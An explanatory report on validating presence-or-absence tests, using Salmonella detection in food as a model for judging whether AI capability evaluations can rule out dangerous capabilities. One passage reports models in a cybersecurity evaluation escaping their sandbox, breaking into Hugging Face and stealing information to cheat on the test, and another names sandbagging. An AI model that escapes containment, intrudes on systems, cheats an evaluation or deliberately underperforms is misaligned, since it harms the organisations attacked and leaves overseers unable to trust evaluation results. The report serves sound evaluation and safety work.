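# Validating presence-or-absence tests, and what this offers for ruling out dangerous AI capabilities

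## Binary laboratory tests and claims that an AI model lacks a capability

A presence-or-absence test, also called a qualitative or binary test, has only two results, "detected" and "not detected". Food laboratories use these tests for dangerous bacteria, sports laboratories for banned drugs, and forensic laboratories for traces of an accelerant in fire debris. *Assessment of performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis* (2021), a guide from Eurachem, a European network for chemical measurement quality, groups these tests together because each returns a classification rather than a number. A "not detected" result is of little use until the laboratory knows the test's detection limit, which is the smallest amount it can reliably find, and its false-negative rate, which is how often it misses what is there.

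AI developers now rely on negative results too. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. If the tests show no such ability, the developer can release the model without the safeguards that a positive result would call for. A rule-out claim is a statement that a model lacks a capability at or above a stated level. An assessor, who may be a regulator, an outside reviewer or a safety team inside the company, has to judge whether the tests can support that claim. The question is whether the assessor can attach a detection limit and a false-negative rate to a negative capability result, as a food laboratory can to a negative result for a bacterium.

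### Looking for Salmonella in 25 grams of cheese

Salmonella is a genus of bacteria and a leading cause of foodborne illness in the United States. *Bacteriological Analytical Manual Chapter 5* (Andrews, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to look for it. For cheese, the analyst weighs 25 g into a sterile blender, adds 225 ml of lactose broth and blends for two minutes. After the mixture has stood for an hour, the analyst corrects its acidity if necessary and incubates it at 35 °C for about 24 hours. This first step, called pre-enrichment, gives any living Salmonella cells time to recover and multiply.

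On the second day, the analyst transfers some of the culture to broths that favour Salmonella over its competitors. On the third day, the analyst puts the culture on plates of agar, a jelly on which Salmonella forms recognisable colonies. The analyst runs biochemical tests on suspicious colonies on the fourth day and confirms the findings on the fifth. The reported result, "Salmonella detected" or "not detected", applies only to those 25 g.

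The test takes five days to give a yes-or-no result because Salmonella often occurs in low numbers, its cells may be injured, and related bacteria may greatly outnumber it, according to NMKL's *Method 71 Salmonella detection in foods*, a Nordic procedure of the same general kind. Most of the work therefore goes into growing the Salmonella to detectable numbers.

The analyte is what a laboratory is testing for, and the matrix is the material being tested. Here the analyte is Salmonella and the matrix is cheese. The matrix can change the result. Cloves, cinnamon, allspice and oregano are toxic enough to interfere with the test, and Andrews and colleagues know of no way to neutralise them. The analyst has to dilute these spices in broth until the toxicity no longer matters, to one part in 100, or one part in 1,000 for cloves. An analyst who handled ground cloves like cheese could suppress any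 Salmonella in the sample and mistakenly report that there was none.

The analyst also runs controls alongside the sample. Some are cultures of Salmonella, which should test positive. These are known positives, samples that independent evidence has already shown to contain the target. Andrews and colleagues require both typical and atypical strains, because an analyst who has only a typical strain for comparison may find it harder to confirm an unusual one. A culture of another bacterium and a batch of broth with nothing added should test negative.

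### Four outcomes and two error rates

Testing a portion of cheese for Salmonella has four possible outcomes, because the result can be positive or negative whether or not the portion contains the bacteria. The table below gives invented figures for each outcome in an imaginary trial, in which a laboratory tests 100 portions that contain Salmonella and 100 that do not.

| Test result | Portion contains Salmonella | Portion contains none |
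|---|---|---|
| Detected | 92 (true positives) | 3 (false positives) |
| Not detected | 8 (false negatives) | 97 (true negatives) |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The false-negative rate is the share of portions containing the target that the test reports as negative. It is calculated from the first column of figures as 8 / (8 + 92), or 8%. The false-positive rate is the share of portions without the target that the test reports as positive. It is calculated from the other column as 3 / (3 + 97), or 3%. Medical laboratories usually quote the complements of these rates, which for this test are a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 97%.

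The 8% differs from the chance that a given negative report is wrong, which also depends on how often contaminated cheese reaches the laboratory. In this trial that was half the time, but only because the laboratory arranged it so. The 8% also applies only to the level of contamination in those 100 portions. A trial with more cells in each portion would normally give a lower figure.

The columns of the table also need a source of truth other than the test being validated. FDA's *Developing Standards and Validating Performance* (2006) uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative" only for studies in which a definitive method establishes whether the organism is present. This is usually a reference method, the accepted procedure against which laboratories compare a new one. Food Quality & Safety, a trade magazine, describes the simple case in which both methods examine the same sample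 and only the reference method finds Salmonella. The sample has been proven to contain the bacterium, so the new method missed it. A laboratory with no reference method and no samples of known content can count its "detected" and "not detected" results, but it cannot fill in any cell of the table.

Which error matters more depends on what happens after the result. *Eurachem/CITAC Guide “Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis”* (2022), a commentary from the Portuguese Institute of Blood and Transplantation on the Eurachem guide, contrasts a blood bank with a pathology laboratory. A blood bank that misses an infection passes it to whoever receives the blood, so it accepts more false positives to miss fewer infections. A pathology laboratory can retest the same patient without harm to third parties, so it can accept a less sensitive test.

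Food testing, like the blood bank, accepts false positives more readily than false negatives, partly because of how samples are processed. The FDA lets its laboratories screen samples on the second day with a quick genetic test. Usually only the positives go on to the slower culture steps, although a sample also goes on if something in the food has interfered with the screening. The culture steps therefore reveal a false positive within days, whereas a sample that falsely screens negative is not tested again.

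### Why validation comes before use

A negative test result looks the same whether the cheese is clean or the test missed the contamination. The only way to learn how often the test misses contamination is to try it on samples whose contents are already known, and laboratories should do this before the cheese goes on sale.

*Guide to Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (Barwick and Tsimillis, 2026) tells laboratories to check every method before routine use, whatever its source, and to show that it is scientifically sound under the conditions in which they will use it. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, a laboratory that adopts a standard method only has to verify that it can achieve the required performance. A laboratory that devises its own method, alters a standard one or uses one outside its original scope has to validate it, which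 means showing by systematic study that the method is fit for its purpose.

Barwick and Tsimillis also specify the order of a validation study. The laboratory first describes unambiguously what it is measuring and how, then sets the performance criterion that the method must meet. A laboratory that chose its criterion after seeing the data could always choose one that its method had met. For a presence-or-absence test, the criterion has to refer to a level of concern, the amount of the target that the test must not miss. The FDA (2019) uses the term "action level" in its guidelines for validating microbiological methods, and defines it as a level of concern that a laboratory must reliably detect, identify or quantify.

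A capability test that a developer has built for itself would, by these rules, count as an in-house method and need full validation.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A capability test evaluates whether an AI model can do a specified dangerous task or help someone do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the Forum's member companies, lists the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out autonomously. The tests range from automated sets of questions, which are quick to run, to studies in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Developers test their own models, often with outside experts in the relevant field. Government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has reported on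 what frontier models can do in biology, chemistry and computer security.

The Forum describes three common ways of drawing a conclusion about risk:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment asks whether the model can supply a skill that experts think stands between a would-be attacker and serious harm, such as competence at the laboratory bench.
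- A threat simulation has people work through a substantial part of a harmless stand-in for the attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much more often those with the model succeed.

Developers use the results in what they call frontier AI safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published one by April 2025. In these frameworks, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The standard example is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. If a model turns out to have such a capability, some frameworks call for particular safeguards or security measures, and others for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If it does not, the developer treats the risk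 as low enough even without safeguards.

A negative result is therefore the cheaper and faster path to release. All three kinds of assessment can produce one. The new model can score below the old one, the bottleneck can still be in place, or people with the model can do no better than those without it. Many of these tests produce scores, but the framework converts each score to a yes or a no, which is enough to make the comparison with laboratory tests apt. Eurachem also counts classification based on measured quantities as qualitative analysis.

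The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a relative assessment will usually be enough for a model behind the frontier, with more demanding assessments reserved for models that it cannot clear. It adds that practice is more flexible, and that developers may run several kinds in parallel. When developers do follow the sequence, it has the same weakness as the FDA's genetic screen, because if the less demanding first test misses something, the more demanding one is never run. A relative assessment also relies on the conclusion reached about the older model, so if the tests on that model missed something, the error carries over to the newer one.

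### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

One genuine success is enough to show that a capability is present. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, moved across systems and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident shows that those models could carry out a serious intrusion, and no error rate is needed to draw that conclusion.

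Positives do need checking, because an evaluator who looked only at the scores in that episode might have credited the models with solving problems whose answers they had stolen. But a positive usually leaves much more evidence to check than a negative does. A successful Salmonella culture produces a colony that another laboratory can examine, and a successful intrusion leaves logs.

When a model fails a capability test, it may lack the capability, or the test may have failed to detect it. CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with the prompts, tools, time, user skill and scaffold (the software that lets a model take actions in sequence). Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance by such means, including extra computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). It plays roughly the same role as the days of enrichment in a Salmonella test,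 and a tester who does too little of it may miss a capability the model has. A model may also refuse to answer because its developer trained it to, and a careless scorer will record the refusal as inability. Finally, a model may deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging and which has no parallel in bacteria.

A negative result can leave several explanations open. In a trial that CSIS cites, with 153 participants in a working biology laboratory, access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The models may have had little to offer for laboratory work, the participants may not have known how to get useful help from them, or a real effect may have been too small for a trial of that size to detect. In a different study, nonexperts with a frontier model had much better odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering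 a virus than nonexperts with only the internet. Both findings can be right, because writing a protocol is not the same as carrying it out, but the laboratory trial alone would not have justified reporting "no uplift in biology."

Food laboratories address this ambiguity by testing a spiked portion, one with a known amount of the target added. When a laboratory wants to use a validated method on a new food from a familiar category, FDA has it test a portion spiked with 30 cells or fewer alongside the unspiked sample. If the spiked portion tests negative, the analysis is void and the laboratory has to start again with the conventional culture method. If it tests positive, the laboratory has evidence that the method can detect the target at that level in that food, so a "not detected" result on the unspiked portion is some evidence that the target is absent.

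A capability test could be checked in the same way, by running it with the same elicitation on a model known to have the capability at the level of concern. If the test missed the capability in that model, a negative result on a new model would not justify releasing the new model. Without such a check, an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound.

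## Stating what is absent, above what level and under what conditions

To show that a batch of food contained no Salmonella at all, a laboratory would have to test every gram with a method that never missed a cell. No such method exists, and testing every gram would destroy the whole batch. Food law therefore sets a requirement that can be checked on a few portions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005), for example, the analyst tests five 25 g portions of pre-cut ready-to-eat fruit using the reference method EN/ISO 6579, and the batch fails if any portion tests positive.

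In 2005 the European Commission's limit for Salmonella read "Absence in 25 g". "Not detected" has since replaced "Absence" in the Commission's criteria, including the copy retained in UK law. The newer wording is more accurate, because five portions can test negative even when the batch is contaminated.

### What five negative portions rule out

Suppose a batch of food contains one Salmonella cell per 100 g, scattered at random. A 25 g portion then contains a quarter of a cell on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of randomly scattered things, gives a probability of e^(−0.25), or 78%, that a portion contains no cells. Even a perfect test would therefore find Salmonella in only 22% of portions.

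Five portions together hold 1.25 cells on average, and the chance that all five are empty is e^(−1.25), or 29%. Even with a perfect test and no laboratory mistakes, about 29% of such batches would pass.

The same calculation for other levels of contamination gives the chance that a perfect test finds Salmonella:

| Cells per 100 g | In one 25 g portion | In at least one of five portions |
|---|---|---|
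| 0.1 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 22% | 71% |
| 2.4 | 45% | 95% |
| 12 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Five negative portions are thus good evidence against 12 cells per 100 g, and almost no evidence against 0.1. (For a real method, a laboratory measures the equivalent figures and plots them as a probability-of-detection curve.)

The table assumes that the method detects Salmonella in every portion that contains it, and that the cells are spread singly. The second assumption matters more, so an assessor who checked only how good the method was would overlook the larger source of error. If the method missed 8% of the portions that contained Salmonella, as in the invented trial described earlier, the 71% would fall only to 68%. If the cells sat in clumps of ten, it would fall to about 12%, because most portions would contain no clump.

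A capability test can miss a capability in both ways too. The suite may include no task that the model can do, or the model may fail a task it can do, by chance or because of poor elicitation.

### A form of words for a negative result

To be meaningful, a negative result must state the target, the level L at or above which it was not detected, the method M, the conditions C and the detection probability P. For the batch of fruit, the result would read "Salmonella not detected at or above 2.4 cells per 100 g, by EN/ISO 6579, in five 25 g portions of a batch on sale, with a detection probability of 95%, assuming randomly scattered cells and a method that misses none."

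P is the chance that the test would have returned "detected" if the contamination had been at L, not the chance that the batch is clean.

A laboratory must report L and P together, because it can always improve one at the expense of the other. For example, the same five portions support a P of 71% when L is one cell per 100 g, and more than 99.9% when L is 12 cells per 100 g. The laboratory should therefore set L before testing, based on the level of concern.

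For an AI model, L is a degree of capability, M is the set of tasks together with the scoring rule, and C covers everything that affects how well the model performs during the test. C needs more detail than it does for food, and should at least include the model version, its tools, the time and computing budget, any fine-tuning, and which safeguards were active.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports tests on a model then nearing release, shows why the safeguards matter. The published benchmark results came from a version with special access for cybersecurity work, not the default configuration. In separate tests, where testers tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber assistance. A "not detected" result from a model that refuses so often might be useful evidence about its safeguards, but not about its skill.

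Elicitation belongs in C for the same reason. In a 2024 review of its own testing, included in its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. To judge that claim, an outside assessor would need a list of the techniques used.

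For an AI model, C should also include a date, because better software can make the model more capable after it is tested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

### Thresholds in the developers' frameworks

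L should come from the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, which play the same role as the FDA's action level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and lists such thresholds among the elements they share. But a threshold is usable in a test only if it is definite enough that two competent testers, given the same model and plenty of time, would agree on whether the model was above it.

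The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but it was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September 2026. The table below lists some of the main thresholds. Where a developer gives alternative conditions, the table shows the more specific one.

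| Threshold | What the developer specifies | What a tester would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; the task runs from making or obtaining the weapon to deploying it | How much help is "significant" |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs, doing work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | How often the team has to succeed |
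| Anthropic: automated AI research | The model replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | What counts as full replacement |
| OpenAI: biology, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training making known threats, compared with people using the tools of 2021 | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, "Critical" | Working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in hardened real-world systems, with no human intervention | How many systems are "many", and at what cost |
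| OpenAI: self-improvement, "Critical" | One generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | How to compare one generation with another |
| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Attackers with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI | The tasks, and how much uplift would cause severe harm |
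| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Comparison with a world without generative AI | The attacker, the targets and the amount of uplift |

The thresholds for AI research come closest to stating a measurable level, since a developer can observe its own costs and rate of progress. Even so, Anthropic had to clarify in April 2026 that its alternative condition, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, referred to progress in AI capabilities and not to the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity would not necessarily double progress, so the two readings set different levels.

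A threshold can be hard to rule out even when it is stated as a number. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier AI research threshold, but added that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI calls its measure of accelerated progress a lagging indicator, which means that by the time a developer observed the acceleration, the capability would already have been in use for months.

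Anthropic and OpenAI specify enough about weapons and cyberattacks for a tester to design a study, but not enough to decide what result would count as negative. A food regulation would have the same gap if it named the bacterium and the food but prohibited only "meaningful" contamination. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the published descriptions contain no numbers.

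This vagueness weakens negative claims more than positive ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI tightened its security accordingly. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI could take that evidence seriously without settling how many systems count as "many". If Astra had broken into neither, a rule-out claim would have depended on that number and on how many other systems the testers had tried.

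Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse mostly describe a harm. Its cyber threshold is uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Testing a model cannot measure expected harm directly. A tester would first have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. There are reasons to define the threshold by harm, since harm is what the framework exists to prevent and a fixed level of skill could become out of date as defences improve. Google DeepMind says it sets its critical levels at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The published cyber threshold does not list those capabilities, so an assessor should ask for them.

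Developers usually test for their published thresholds indirectly. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", based on evaluation results and other evidence, which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. OpenAI compares scores on proxy tasks with performance levels it chose in advance. It notes that some of these evaluations can help to rule out a threshold even though a high score would not prove that the model had reached it. This makes sense if the proxy tasks are easier than the harmful activity, because a model that fails them despite proper elicitation is unlikely to manage the activity itself. However, using easier tasks also produces more false positives.

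An assessor needs to see the published threshold, the proxy score, and evidence that a model at the threshold would exceed that score. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so its assessors will have to establish M case by case.

### What "level" could mean for a capability

The developers' thresholds draw on several quantities, rather than a single one such as the concentration of bacteria. Three of them could serve as L: the model's success rate on tasks, the resources of the attacker it would help, and the measured uplift it gives to people.

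Success rate is the easiest to measure. "Completes tasks of this difficulty in at least 5% of attempts" is nearly as definite as a number of cells per 100 g, and another tester can repeat the count. Difficulty needs its own scale, such as the time a skilled person takes. Success rate is also easy to confuse with detection probability. Here L is the 5% success rate, a property of the model, and P is the detection probability, the chance that the test flags a model with that success rate.

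Even a low success rate can be worrying. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. This matters much more for attacks that software can repeat cheaply and unnoticed than for attacks where each failure wastes months or alerts the victim.

The main objection to success rates is that exercises differ from real attacks. An exercise may leave out the defenders, or test a skill that real attackers don't need. Benchmarks can also become less informative over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the benchmark was contaminated, so it built another from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Leaked answers tend to inflate scores, so they cast more doubt on findings that a capability is present than on claims that it is absent.

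Defining L by the attacker's skill, money and time ties the test to the attackers the developer is worried about and shows how much effort the tester should make. If the concern is a team with millions of dollars, a test that used a few hundred dollars of computing would not rule out the capability. Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

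Levels are hard to rank because skill, money and time can substitute for one another. A model might be enough for a patient novice but useless to an expert in a hurry, and it is not obvious which of these is the higher level. Baselines also become harder to reproduce over time. OpenAI compares novices with people who have only the tools of 2021, and Anthropic imagines a world with only the best models of 2023, but a tester today has to recruit people who may have spent years learning from newer models.

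Measured uplift, the difference the model makes to people attempting a task, comes closest to the actual harm. The control group provides the baseline, and the result reflects how well users can get help from the model. But these studies are slow and expensive, have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task, and can easily have too few participants. The 153-person laboratory trial described earlier could not distinguish a small effect from none.

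The developer also has to say whether it expresses uplift as a ratio or a difference. If the share of people who succeed rises from 2% to 6% with the model's help (invented figures), the success rate has tripled but has risen by only four percentage points. This would meet a threshold of "double the success rate" but not one of "ten points more". Uplift also means little for a model that carries out an attack with no human help.

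The best definition of L depends on who does the work. When the model acts alone, as in an automated network intrusion, success rate is the most practical definition, provided the developer explains what kind of attacker the tasks and budget represent. When a person has to do the laboratory work, L is hard to define without measuring uplift.

### From a developer's claim to an assessor's wording

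A hypothetical developer announces, "Our model cannot complete multi-step network intrusion exercises." It tested the model on a suite of 40 exercises, with 10 attempts at each. Any success would have counted as "detected", but the model had none. The developer also ran the suite on 12 known positives, models that independent evidence had shown to be capable of such intrusions, and detected the capability in 11 of them.

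In the announcement, the developer claims far more than this evidence could support. "Cannot" means that the capability is absent altogether, on every exercise anyone might devise and at every budget. The developer has not said how often a model would have to succeed to be dangerous, so there is no L. The known positives are evidence about P, but only for models about as capable as they are. If all 12 were far above the level of concern, even a poor test could detect them, just as it could detect heavily contaminated cheese.

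The assessor's report could replace the announcement with the following wording, once there is evidence to put numbers to L and P:

> **The test did not detect network intrusion capability.** The developer gave the model 10 attempts at each of 40 multi-step intrusion exercises and counted any success as a detection. The model did not succeed in any attempt. The annex gives the test date, the model version, its tools, prompts and fine-tuning, the time and computing budget for each attempt, and the active safeguards. The level of concern is a model that completes exercises of this difficulty in at least L of its attempts, which represents an attacker with the skill, money and time described in the annex. The suite would flag a model at that level with a probability of at least P. The evidence for P includes a trial under the same conditions on 12 known positives, of which the suite flagged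 11. The result does not show that the model is incapable of network intrusion. It does not cover success rates below L, other kinds of intrusion, later versions of the model, or attackers with better tools or larger budgets.

If the developer cannot support a value for both L and P, the assessor should change the heading to "no conclusion" and replace the second and third paragraphs with this:

> The developer has not shown what level of capability the suite can detect, or how reliably, so the absence of successes does not support a claim that the model lacks the capability.

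## Measuring the detection limit with a probability-of-detection curve

To quantify L and P, a tester needs to know how the chance of a "detected" result rises with the amount of the target. A food laboratory measures this by spiking portions of food with the target at several levels, testing them all and plotting the share of positives against the level. The resulting curve gives the probability of detection (POD) at each level. For a test on one portion, P is the POD at L. LOD50 and LOD95 are the levels at which the POD reaches 50% and 95%, respectively.

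### Blank, middle and high portions

For a method that one laboratory is validating by itself, the FDA asks for three levels in each food:

| Level | Portions | What the results should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, with nothing added | 5 | All negative |
| Middle, or "fractional" | 20 | 50% positive, give or take 25 points |
| High, about ten times the middle | 5 | All positive |

A positive blank points to a laboratory error and can disqualify the data, as can a middle level whose results fall outside the 25% to 75% band. When a laboratory compares a new method with a reference method, the guidelines' main text requires both methods' results to fall in that band, but a table note accepts "one or both". An assessor should therefore find out which rule a study followed.

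The laboratory also tries to make the added cells behave like real contamination, because freshly grown cells would be easier to find than cells that had survived cold or drying. It refrigerates spiked perishable food for 48 to 72 hours before testing, and stores spiked frozen or shelf-stable food for at least two weeks. In one food, the laboratory adds a competitor, a different bacterium that reacts similarly in the test, at ten times the level of the target.

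Hitting the middle level takes some luck, because the laboratory has to guess in advance where its method begins to fail. The *Detection Limits Working Group (DLWG) Executive Summary* (2006) from AOAC International, an association that publishes official methods of analysis, proposes avoiding this guess through dilution to extinction. The laboratory starts with heavily contaminated food and keeps diluting it with clean food until every portion tests negative. At least one dilution in between should give mixed results.

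The middle level gets 20 of the 30 portions because only mixed results locate the detection limit. Suppose one method detects every cell and another detects each cell with 50% probability. At 6.9 cells per portion, the better method has a 99.5% chance of finding all five high-level portions positive and the worse one has an 85% chance, so the high level hardly distinguishes them. At 0.69 cells per portion, the methods would on average find 50% and 29% of portions positive, and 20 portions begin to show the difference.

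By the formula in the next subsection, a portion at the level where 50% of portions test positive provides about ten times as much statistical information about the detection limit as a portion at ten times that level. A blank provides none. The most informative level is where about 80% of portions are positive, but a portion at the 50% level still provides three-quarters as much information. Aiming for 50% also keeps the portions informative if the actual level is somewhat higher or lower than intended.

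Even so, testing 20 portions gives only a rough estimate of the limit. If 10 of the 20 are positive, the 95% confidence interval for the POD is 27% to 73%, and the LOD50 could be from about half to about twice the estimate.

To copy this design, a capability tester would need models with known levels of the capability, including some in which the test detects it only about half the time.

### The single-hit model

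Testing at three levels gives three points, and the laboratory needs a formula to draw a curve through them. A simple formula for bacteria assumes that a single cell is enough to turn the test positive, that cells act independently, and that the test gives no false positives.

Let x be the average number of cells per portion, and let λ be the chance that any one cell survives, multiplies and produces a positive result. If a portion contains exactly k cells, the test misses all of them with probability (1 − λ)^k. The number of cells varies from portion to portion according to the Poisson distribution, so the overall chance of a negative result is the average of (1 − λ)^k over all values of k:

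Σ e^(−x) · x^k / k! · (1 − λ)^k = e^(−x) · e^(x(1 − λ)) = e^(−λx)

The probability of detection is therefore

POD = 1 − e^(−λx)

*Efficient estimation of the limit of detection* (Uhlig and Gowik, 2017) uses the same formula and calls λ the sensitivity parameter. λ is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for a useless one.

Setting the POD to 50% gives LOD50 = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ. Setting it to 95% gives LOD95 = ln 20 / λ, or about 3.0 / λ. Their ratio is ln 20 / ln 2, or about 4.3, whatever the value of λ, so under this model a laboratory can multiply its measured LOD50 by 4.3 to get the LOD95.

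| | λ = 1 (perfect) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOD50, cells per portion | 0.69 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| LOD95, cells per portion | 3.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| POD at 1 cell per portion | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| POD at 10 cells per portion | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

At 0.69 cells per portion, half the portions are empty, so even a perfect test is positive only half the time. The POD depends on both chance in sampling and the quality of the method, so 100% minus the POD is not the false-negative rate defined earlier. For example, when λ is 0.5, a quarter of the portions at the LOD50 are empty and another quarter contain cells that the test misses, so the test misses a third of the contaminated portions.

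The high level provides a check on the model. If the middle level gives 50% positives, the model predicts 99.9% at ten times that level, so even one negative among the five high portions suggests another problem, such as clumped cells or an ingredient that stopped them growing in some portions. The check is weaker when the middle level gives only 25% positives, the lower edge of the permitted band, because a method that follows the model perfectly then has a one-in-four chance of missing at least one high portion.

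Passing the check is also weak evidence of reliability. A method that missed 10% of heavily contaminated portions would still get five positives out of five 59% of the time.

### A worked example, and an error in it

*Proposed Use of a 50 % Limit of Detection Value* (2005), written for an AOAC International task force, works through a set of invented results:

| Cells per 25 g portion | Positive results |
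|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 5 of 10 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 100 | 10 of 10 |

The paper estimates the LOD50 by the Spearman-Kärber method, which toxicologists use to find the dose that kills half the animals in an experiment. The method needs no formula for the curve. For each pair of neighboring levels, it calculates the rise in the share of positives and the midpoint of the levels' logarithms. The average of the midpoints, weighted by the rises, is the logarithm of the LOD50.

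Zero has no logarithm, so the paper puts the blank at 0.1 cells. The three intervals then contribute:

- from 0.1 to 1 cell, a rise of 0.5 at a midpoint of −0.5, which contributes −0.25;
- from 1 to 10 cells, a rise of 0.4 at a midpoint of 0.5, which contributes 0.20;
- from 10 to 100 cells, a rise of 0.1 at a midpoint of 1.5, which contributes 0.15.

The total is 0.10, and 10^0.10 is 1.26 cells per portion. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 3.03.

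The estimate depends on the value chosen for the blank. If the paper had used 0.01 cells instead of 0.1, the same results would have given an LOD50 of 0.71. The paper argues that 0.1 is about where the straight middle part of the curve would reach zero if extended. That is reasonable, but the choice is still a convention. AOAC International's summary the following year put its blanks at 1 cell per 25 g.

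The paper then derives an LOD90 (the level with a 90% chance of detection) of 2.87 cells, stating that the calculation assumes the Poisson equation. But under the single-hit model, an LOD50 of 1.26 implies that λ is 0.55, which gives an LOD90 of ln 10 / 0.55, or 4.19 cells.

The paper does not show how it got 2.87, but the figure equals 1.26 plus 1.61 (ln 5). For a perfect test, 1.61 is also the gap between the LOD50 (0.69) and the LOD90 (2.30). The paper seems to have kept that gap and shifted the curve to the right. A less sensitive method stretches the curve instead. If each cell has only a 55% chance of producing a positive, the tester needs 1/0.55 times as many cells to reach any given POD, so both limits and the gap between them grow by that factor. The shifted curve also gives a negative probability of detection below 0.57 cells per portion, which is impossible.

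The error is small for a good method and large for a poor one. With an LOD50 of 10 cells, shifting gives an LOD90 of 11.6, whereas stretching gives 33. It is also in the dangerous direction, since it makes a method look more reliable than it is. (The paper contains another slip. It gives the LOD50 of a perfect test as 0.307 cells per portion, which is 1 − ln 2. The right figure is ln 2, or 0.69, and AOAC International's summary agrees with it.)

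The correct conversion still relies on the single-hit model, and these invented results fit that model poorly. With λ at 0.55, a portion with ten cells should test positive 99.6% of the time, so at least one miss in ten such portions would happen in only about 4% of trials. An alternative is to fit the single-hit curve to all the results by maximum likelihood. This method chooses the λ that makes the observed results most probable, which here is 0.35, giving an LOD50 of 2.0 cells and an LOD95 of 8.7. It needs no made-up value for the blank, and it gives more weight to the miss at ten cells.

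The choice of calculation could decide whether a laboratory may use the method. If the level of concern were five cells per portion and the laboratory had to detect it 95% of the time, the method would pass under the shifted curve (LOD95 of 3.6), narrowly fail under the stretched curve (5.4), and clearly fail under the maximum-likelihood fit. An assessor should therefore ask whether the laboratory measured the LOD95 or extrapolated it from an LOD50, and by what formula. The most convincing evidence comes from testing a good number of portions at the level of concern.

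### Comparing a new method with a reference method

A laboratory rarely knows exactly how many cells it has added when the intended number is about one. It usually estimates the number by testing many diluted portions with the reference method and calculating from the share that test negative. This calculation assumes that the reference method is perfect. If the reference method detects only half the cells, the laboratory underestimates the contamination by half, and the new method's LOD50 is calculated as half its true value.

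One solution is to compare the two methods directly at the same level. Wehling and colleagues (2011) explain the basis for this in *Probability of Detection (POD) as a Statistical Model for the Validation of Qualitative Methods*, which NMKL's *NordVal International Protocol No. 1* (2026) cites. They treat the POD as the basic measure of a yes-or-no method, and estimate it at each level as the fraction of portions that test positive. At the blank level, the POD is the false-positive rate. The analyst subtracts the reference method's POD from the new method's and calculates a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the methods differ significantly at that level.

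Suppose the reference method finds Salmonella in 12 of 20 portions and the new method finds it in 8 of another 20. The difference in POD is −20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −46 to +10. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the new method could still be much worse, so an assessor should not accept "no significant difference" from a study this small as evidence that the methods are equivalent.

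The difference in POD also depends on the level of contamination. If one method's LOD50 is twice the other's, their PODs can differ by up to 25 percentage points in the middle of the curve and by almost nothing at the top. A developer could therefore make a poor method look equivalent by testing heavily contaminated samples.

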